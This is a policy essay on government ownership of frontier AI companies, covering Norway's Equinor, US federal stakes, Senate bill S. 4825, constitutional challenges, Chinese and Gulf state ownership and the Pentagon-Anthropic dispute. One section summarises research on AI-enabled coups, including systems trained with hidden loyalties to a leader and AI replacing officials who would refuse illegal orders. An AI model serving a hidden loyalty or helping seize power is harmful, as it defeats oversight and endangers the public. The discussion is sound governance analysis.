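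The Norwegian state directly owns 67% of Equinor and also regulates it. Norway has taxed carbon emissions from offshore platforms since 1991, which suggests that it doesn't simply protect its company. But it still issues exploration licences. In 2020, when oil prices collapsed, parliament temporarily let oil companies deduct their investments from tax sooner. At Equinor's annual meetings, the state has voted against shareholder proposals to bring the company's plans into line with the Paris climate agreement.

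Norway taxes offshore profits at 78%, so it would have strong financial reasons to favour oil even if it owned no part of Equinor. The table shows how much of an extra dollar of profit each government would receive through tax and its claim as a shareholder if the company paid the full tax rate.

| Company | From tax | From shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinor in Norwegian waters, 67% state-owned | 78 cents | 15 cents | 93 cents |
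| US AI company with a 5% public stake | 21 cents | 4 cents | 25 cents |
| US AI company with a 50% public stake | 21 cents | 39.5 cents | 60.5 cents |

Norway would keep more than four-fifths of its financial interest in oil and gas if it sold Equinor, whereas the American government would nearly triple its financial interest in an AI company by taking half of it. We therefore can't infer from Norway how shares alone affect a regulator, but its example shows that a government with a large interest in an industry may tax that industry's pollution heavily and still want it to expand.

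Evidence from neighbouring countries also suggests that the amount at stake matters more than who holds the shares. Britain sold most of its state oil holdings in the 1980s and kept issuing new licences for decades. Denmark, whose state oil company takes a 20% share in new licences, ended its licensing rounds in 2020, but by then Danish production was small and falling.

### How Washington has treated companies it part-owns

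The US government has made several favourable decisions about companies at the same time as it bought into them.

- Intel: when the Commerce Department took its stake in August 2025, it dropped construction milestones and profit-sharing terms that had come with Intel's earlier federal grants.
- Trilogy Metals: on 6 October 2025, President Trump approved a road through the Alaskan wilderness that the mining company needed to reach its deposits. The White House announced the same day that the government would buy 10% of the company.
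- MP Materials: the Defense Department's guaranteed price for the company's magnet metals came in the same deal as its shares.
- L3Harris: in January 2026, the Defense Department agreed to invest $1 billion in the company's missile-engine business, which sells to the department.

None of these cases shows that owning shares made officials more lenient. Trump ordered officials to reverse the Biden administration's 2024 rejection of the Alaskan road on his first day back in office, more than eight months before the Trilogy purchase. At Intel and MP Materials, the government wanted the factories and used both shares and easier terms to get them. L3Harris is the clearest conflict of interest, because the department will have to choose between a supplier it has invested in and that supplier's competitors, but the investment doesn't prove that it has chosen unfairly.

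The Federal Trade Commission cleared Nvidia's $5 billion purchase of Intel shares in December 2025 after an antitrust review. The purchase helped Intel, whose largest shareholder was the US government. But Nvidia was buying only a small minority stake, which regulators often allow.

The strongest case of money affecting a licensing decision involves companies in which the government had no shares. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. When Trump agreed in December to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there, he said the government would take 25%. If the 880,000 chips the Commerce Department later approved sold for $30,000 each, the government's share would be $6.6 billion. Officials had decided to allow the weaker chips before the 15% deal, so the money didn't cause that decision. But the government now earns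 more from approving H200 sales than from refusing them, and critics of public stakes fear this kind of incentive.

An older case, General Motors, shows how the same regulator acted before, during and after public ownership. The US government owned about 61% of GM after its 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in December 2013. In 2007, the car-safety agency decided not to investigate complaints linked to GM's faulty ignition switches, which cut the engine and disabled airbags. It made the same decision in 2010, when the government was a shareholder. In 2014, after the sale, it fined GM $35 million for reporting the defect late. The fine is consistent with the theory that ownership softens regulators, but the agency had also declined to investigate in 2007, before the government owned any shares. It also had much better evidence by 2014, because GM had admitted the defect.

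### Separating the owner from the regulator

The usual remedy is for one part of government to hold the shares and another to regulate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has non-binding guidelines on state-owned enterprises that call for a clear separation between the state's role as owner and its other roles, especially regulation. They also say that state-owned companies shouldn't be exempt from general laws. Kalash proposes something similar for AI, with the shares in a ring-fenced fund that no regulating or purchasing ministry controls.

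In the United States, the Commerce Department is already both a shareholder and a regulator. It holds the government's shares in Intel and decides which AI chips American companies may export. It also tests AI models, and it imposed the June 2026 controls on Anthropic. If the government took a stake in Anthropic or OpenAI and gave it to the same department, one cabinet secretary would oversee a major stake in a company whose models he could switch off.

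S. 4825 does better, because a commission would vote the shares and the president couldn't remove its members at will. But the commission would sit inside the Treasury, whose secretary would adjust the compute threshold that helps determine which companies the government half-owns. Commissioners would have to give up any shares in AI companies and couldn't work for one for five years after leaving, but these rules address only personal gain, not an official's desire for the public's fund to grow.

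Separating regulators from owners may not be enough. The regulators Konisky and Teodoro studied were separate from most of the facilities' owners, yet they fined public facilities less often than private ones. Norway moved its Equinor shares from the oil ministry to the industry ministry in 2022, but it still offers oil companies new exploration areas every year. Both ministers sit in the same cabinet, which has to balance one budget.

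Separating regulation from ownership can stop a department from considering its own investment when it decides a particular case, much as splitting the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped the promoters of nuclear power from overruling safety decisions. Separation works best when the regulator has its own budget, publishes its decisions and has leaders who can't be fired for upsetting the owner.

### A promise not to rescue

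S. 4825 bars the fund from giving money to an AI company to prevent its failure. The ban covers only the fund's money, so Congress could still pay for a rescue from general taxation, and the Energy Department could still offer loans. Lenders might therefore expect a rescue despite the ban and watch the companies' finances less closely.

The history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that Congress created, supports this worry. Their securities carried a statement that the US government did not guarantee them, but investors lent to the companies cheaply because they expected the government to help. In September 2008 the government took control of both and eventually put about $190 billion into them.

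The government owned no shares in either company before the crisis. It stepped in because their failure would have wrecked the housing market. The government might rescue a large AI company for similar reasons if hospitals, banks and the armed forces relied on its models. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the government has already begun to bail out the industry through tax credits, help with foreign sales and direct investment, most of which doesn't require the government to own shares.

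A stake probably makes a rescue somewhat more likely, but a better clause could reduce the damage. Kalash suggests rules against automatic rescue and agreements that keep essential public services running if a company fails. If a hospital could keep using a bankrupt company's model under a new operator, the government would have less need to save the company's shareholders. The sponsors of S. 4825 say that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. This is true in that the government wouldn't have paid for its shares, but a crash would still shrink the annual payments to the public.

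### Keeping the company under ordinary law

Kalash would also attach four conditions to any stake: no immunity from antitrust law, no waiver of liability, no preference in government purchasing and no protection from safety rules. S. 4825 does not grant AI companies such immunity, but it does not rule it out either. The bill also legally protects board decisions that serve its five goals, one of which is financial solvency. A board that cut safety spending to keep the company solvent might try to use this protection if its shareholders sued, though people the company injured could still sue.

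Immunity can also arise when no law explicitly grants it. In 2004, the Supreme Court held that companies couldn't sue the US Postal Service under federal antitrust law, because the Postal Service was part of the government. A company with a federal shareholder is in a different legal position, but an explicit clause would prevent a long argument about whether it is immune.

Such a clause would be much less useful against a regulator that chose not to act, because an agency that never opens an investigation leaves no decision for a court to review. Congress could require regulators to publish their reasons whenever they close a case against a company in which the government owns shares. It could also leave enforcement open to people who don't answer to the federal government, such as injured customers, state attorneys general and foreign regulators. The European Commission would have no investment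 to lose if it withdrew a half-American-owned model from its market. State attorneys general are in a weaker position, because Congress may override the state AI laws they enforce. If it did so while the federal government took a large stake in the companies those laws regulate, it would remove some of the regulators with the least to lose from strict enforcement.

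## Who controls the public owner?

When a government buys part of an AI company, whoever directs its stake gets the decision rights that come with it. One president could use a fund with half the votes in every large lab to delay a dangerous model, and another could use it to help him spy on his opponents. The fund's value for steering AI therefore depends on what the people in charge want and who can stop them.

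### The commission in S. 4825

Senator Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would have a seven-member commission vote the public's half of each large AI company. The president would choose the members from lists of candidates. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats, including the chair's, and the Speaker of the House would draw up the other three.

The bill follows a proposal by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. Their *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* describes the commission as modelled on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to shield it from political pressure. But the Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president can't normally replace them all at once. The commissioners would serve five-year terms, which the bill doesn't stagger. If the Senate confirmed the first seven within a few months, all the seats would fall vacant around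 the same time five years later.

The lists would do little to restrain a president whose party controlled both houses of Congress, because the minority party's leaders don't draw up any. The bill allows no more than four commissioners from one party, but a president could fill the other three seats with independents who agreed with him.

The commission's quarterly voting record would show the public whom it elected to a company's board, but not how those directors voted on releasing a model or selling it to the police.

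### Can the president fire the commissioners?

The bill would let the president fire a commissioner only for failings such as neglect of duty. Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) struck down a limit with the same wording, which had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) since 1914. President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without accusing them of misconduct. The Court held 6–3 that the president must be able to fire officials who exercise executive power on his behalf.

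On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Congress can protect the Federal Reserve's governors from removal without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The AI commission's lawyers would have to argue that the commission resembles the Federal Reserve more than the FTC. They could point out that it would vote shares, as any investor does, and wouldn't do the things that the Court called executive in the FTC's case, such as writing binding rules, judging companies and suing them on the government's behalf. The Court also said that some offices created by Congress carry no executive power.

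But the commission would sit inside the Treasury, manage federal property and pursue five goals set by Congress. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, quoted in Talking Points Memo, reads *Slaughter* to mean that any agency that executes a congressional mandate against private parties must answer to the president. Outvoting a company's private owners might count as executing a mandate against them.

History also gives the commission little support. The Court's exception for the Federal Reserve rests on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. The government owned minority stakes in both banks, as Lawfare notes, but AI companies have no comparable tradition. National Law Review expects more lawsuits over bodies that claim a special historical or "quasi-private" status. The removal limit would probably be struck down, though the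 Court hasn't settled the question.

In earlier cases, the Court struck down an invalid removal limit and left the rest of the law in force. If it did that here, the fund would keep half of the votes in every large AI company, and the president could fire anyone who used them in a way he disliked. If four commissioners opposed his plan and three supported it, he could fire the four. Since the bill sets no quorum, the other three might keep voting the shares without waiting for the Senate to confirm replacements.

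Congress could add a clause removing the shares' voting rights if a court struck down the removal limit. It could also give the shares to a body outside the government. The Court named Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts as examples of bodies chartered by Congress. A president would find an owner of that kind much harder to capture, but voters would have less say over it.

### Would the share transfer survive in court?

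The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that seizing half of a company's stock is plainly a taking, which the Fifth Amendment forbids without just compensation. He wrote before Sanders published the bill's text, but his main argument still applies. He reasons that if calling a seizure a tax made it legal, the government could take over a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights.

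Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that nothing requires a tax to be paid in cash. In 1929, the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed its oyster beds. S. 4825 would also make companies issue new shares, so no investor would have to hand over existing ones, though the total number of shares would double.

The oyster case shows that a tax can be paid in kind, but it doesn't establish that the bill's levy is a tax. The bill calls the levy an excise on AI activity, yet the amount depends on what a company is worth. If two companies each sold $250 million of AI services, one that investors valued at $1 billion would owe $500 million, while one valued at $100 billion would owe $50 billion. Challengers would also cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, where the Court found in 2015 that the government had taken raisin growers' property by requiring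 them to hand over part of their crop.

The transfer would therefore probably fail unless the government paid for the shares. By the sponsors' estimate, that would cost $7 trillion, more than the federal government collects in a year.

A veto over named decisions would take away much less of a company's value, so any compensation should be much smaller. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) thinks that control is the main reason for public ownership and that the government needs a golden share to get it. He points to the golden shares that Britain and other countries have used to regulate privatised utilities.

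He also doubts that the public would keep its 50% stake. AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz believe the fund could sell regularly without losing influence. But if it sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years, unless the companies issued new stock and had to give the fund matching shares.

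### Stakes taken without a new law

The Trump administration has acquired its stakes without asking Congress for a new law. Lawfare traces each to a broad reading of an existing one:

- US Steel: a committee that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks can make "any agreement or condition" with the companies to reduce those risks. The law doesn't mention golden shares, but it doesn't rule them out.
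- Intel: a 2022 law funded financial assistance for chipmakers. The Senate never adopted an amendment that would have made the government take equity or warrants in return, but the law doesn't forbid it.
- MP Materials: the Defense Production Act lets the president support industrial capacity "without regard to the limitations of existing law", as long as Congress has provided the money.

The main law on the other side, from 1945, lets an agency acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if Congress specifically allows it. The government can answer that it owns a minority of Intel and doesn't use the company as an agency. Opponents could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political significance. But few people are in a position to sue, because the companies agreed to the deals. By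 contrast, when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, their owners sued and won.

A president could use the same methods on AI companies. Funds from the Gulf states have invested in several American labs, and the government could make a golden share a condition of approving a larger foreign investment.

The administration can use such a share without outside approval. US Steel's amended charter gives the vetoes to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments. Trump also ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a sovereign wealth fund within 90 days, but they had released no details by June 2026, according to Reason (2026). Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that this administration or the next could unwind such private deals without giving the public a chance to object.

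Somin and the Cato Institute (2026) give the same warning to opposing political camps. Somin asks Sanders's supporters whether they want Trump to control AI, while Cato tells Trump's supporters that the left can use the tools he has created.

### China's one-percent shares

The Chinese state gains control through very small holdings that it calls special management shares. In April 2021, a state company whose owners include a fund set up by China's internet regulator bought 1% of the main domestic subsidiary of ByteDance, which runs the video app Douyin and now the chatbot Doubao. The buyer appointed a former official of the regulator to one of the subsidiary's three board seats. According to the Financial Times, he had a say over strategy, mergers and senior executives' pay, and could control content on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. ByteDance said the stake didn't affect its business outside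 China.

A similar 1% stake in a subsidiary of the social network Weibo cost about 10.7 million yuan, or $1.5 million. It came with one of three board seats and a veto over certain content decisions and future financing. In 2023, the state took a 1% stake in a unit of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

Leaked documents from Weibo's early years suggest why the state wanted someone inside the company. The political scientist Blake Miller found that Weibo had disobeyed about 16% of the government's censorship orders, largely because it didn't want to censor more strictly than its competitor Tencent. With directors at both companies, the state could have removed that worry.

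It is hard to tell how much the shares have changed, because Chinese law already requires these companies to censor. Since 2023, providers of public chatbots have also had to uphold "core socialist values". When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, it refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, although nobody had reported a state shareholding in the company. The shares probably affect the state's access to managers and information more than what a chatbot may say.

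State investors can also put off the companies they want to influence. In a field experiment in China's venture capital market, the economists Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu found that private firms generally disliked investors with government ties. The best-performing firms disliked them most, mainly because they feared political interference.

### State-owned AI in the Gulf

Rulers in the Gulf are much closer to the companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, the country's leading AI company. He also chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both.

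These states use ownership mainly to expand AI. They want income that doesn't depend on oil, access to American chips, and models that work well in Arabic. G42 shows that a state owner can change a company's suppliers and partners to suit the country's foreign policy. Under pressure from Washington, the company began removing Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

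Neither country has a parliament that can remove its rulers, so no independent body can check whether those rulers would use the same control for surveillance. As a minority investor in American labs, MGX has no known power over their releases.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A democratic government can also want uses of AI that a company refuses. In July 2025, the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026, it demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

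The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a deadline of 27 February. Officials threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, the law the department had relied on for its stake in MP Materials. When the company still refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would keep military contractors from using its models in their work for the department. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

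In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they looked like illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

The two sides disagreed about who should make decisions that the law left open. The Pentagon argued that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. This argument is strong where Congress has considered a use and allowed it. It is weaker for surveillance, because AI can build a detailed picture of someone's life from records that officials may lawfully buy, and Congress wrote most of the relevant laws before this was practical.

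Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's demand because the government was only its customer. If the government had held half of Anthropic's votes, it could have tried to elect directors who would change the company's policy. S. 4825 would require those directors to promote public safety, but a president who could fire the commissioners might insist that surveillance promotes public safety. The fund would hold half of OpenAI, Google's AI business and xAI as well, so a president could try to overcome refusals at every large American lab at once. In the actual dispute, Anthropic's refusal made the demand public but didn't deprive the Pentagon of a frontier model, because of OpenAI's agreement.

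### Could control of AI help a leader seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the broader danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who seizes power today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do most of their work, a small group might not need them. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them.
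- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system during training, so that it served that person after the army or a ministry had adopted it.
- A few people could get exclusive use of very strong abilities in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

Davidson and his co-authors worry about company executives as well as heads of state. Private control is already concentrated, since the founders of Anthropic and Meta can outvote all their other shareholders. A public owner with access to a lab's training records might detect a hidden loyalty in a model that outside testers missed.

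But a company executive doesn't command an army or a police force, and a government can switch off a company's models, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026. A head of state already commands both and mainly lacks people who will carry out illegal orders. Control of the labs could give him AI systems that would carry them out, and could also remove the labs as a possible source of resistance. The danger from private control would be greater if one company got so far ahead that the government depended on it and couldn't check its systems.

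Either kind of takeover is harder when several labs compete, because nobody has exclusive access. In 2024, Hadshar and Davidson argued against merging Western AI development into one project, partly for this reason. S. 4825 would give all the labs the same largest shareholder without merging them.

A golden share is safer in this respect than a majority of votes, because its holder couldn't order a lab to build a surveillance system. The holder might still get one by vetoing a release until the company signed a contract to build it. Congress could reduce that risk by listing the grounds for a veto, requiring the holder to publish its reasons, and letting companies appeal to a court.

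Davidson and his co-authors propose measures that don't depend on who owns the labs. Developers would train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let independent auditors check the systems for hidden loyalties, and give several bodies, including legislatures and courts, access to advanced AI.

### Other kinds of owner

The government could keep the president away from the shares by giving them to somebody else.

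| Owner | Who could redirect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent fund | Whoever can change its law or replace its board | Politicians can rewrite its mandate |
| Citizens, each with their own shares | Nobody, unless people sell | Most people won't vote |
| Several states together | A large enough group of members | Slow, and the largest member can leave |

An independent fund is safest if no single government can change its rules. Canada's national pension fund comes close, because changing its governing law requires the agreement of the federal government and two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population. Norway's fund has less protection. In November 2025, parliament suspended the fund's ethical rules on selling shares after ministers warned that the rules might force it to sell its stakes in companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. The suspension may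 have been sensible, but it shows how quickly politicians can change a fund's mandate.

If citizens held the shares directly, a president would have no commission to capture. But if the public held half of a company, each American would own about one 680-millionth of it, and so would have very little reason to study a vote on AI safety. If citizens voted 30% of their shares and other investors voted 90% of theirs, citizens would cast only a quarter of the votes despite owning half of the company. They could let an organisation of their choice, such as a union or a safety group, vote for them, but the founders of AI companies would still be much better organised.

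Several governments could also own a lab together. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed in 2025 that an international AI project could learn from Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites. Eleven countries set it up in 1964. Members' votes depended on how much they had invested, and the United States began with about 61%. Major decisions needed a share of the votes 12.5 percentage points larger than the largest member's, so the United States could block any major decision but needed partners with about a third of the remaining votes to pass one. A later agreement limited any member to 40% of the votes.

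If several governments jointly owned a lab, a president who wanted to use it to keep power would need the others' consent. But the governments might be too slow to pause a training run, unless they let a small group stop one and required a larger majority to restart it.

The United States also had a stronger reason to share satellites than it has to share AI. A satellite network is of little use without ground stations in other countries, while an American lab can train and sell a model without foreign partners. Foreign governments still have some bargaining power, since the machines that print advanced chips come from the Netherlands and most of the chips come from Taiwan. Intelsat's members had promised to avoid competing systems that would do the organization significant economic harm, but in 1984 President Reagan decided that private American competitors were in the national interest.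 Intelsat became a private company in 2001.
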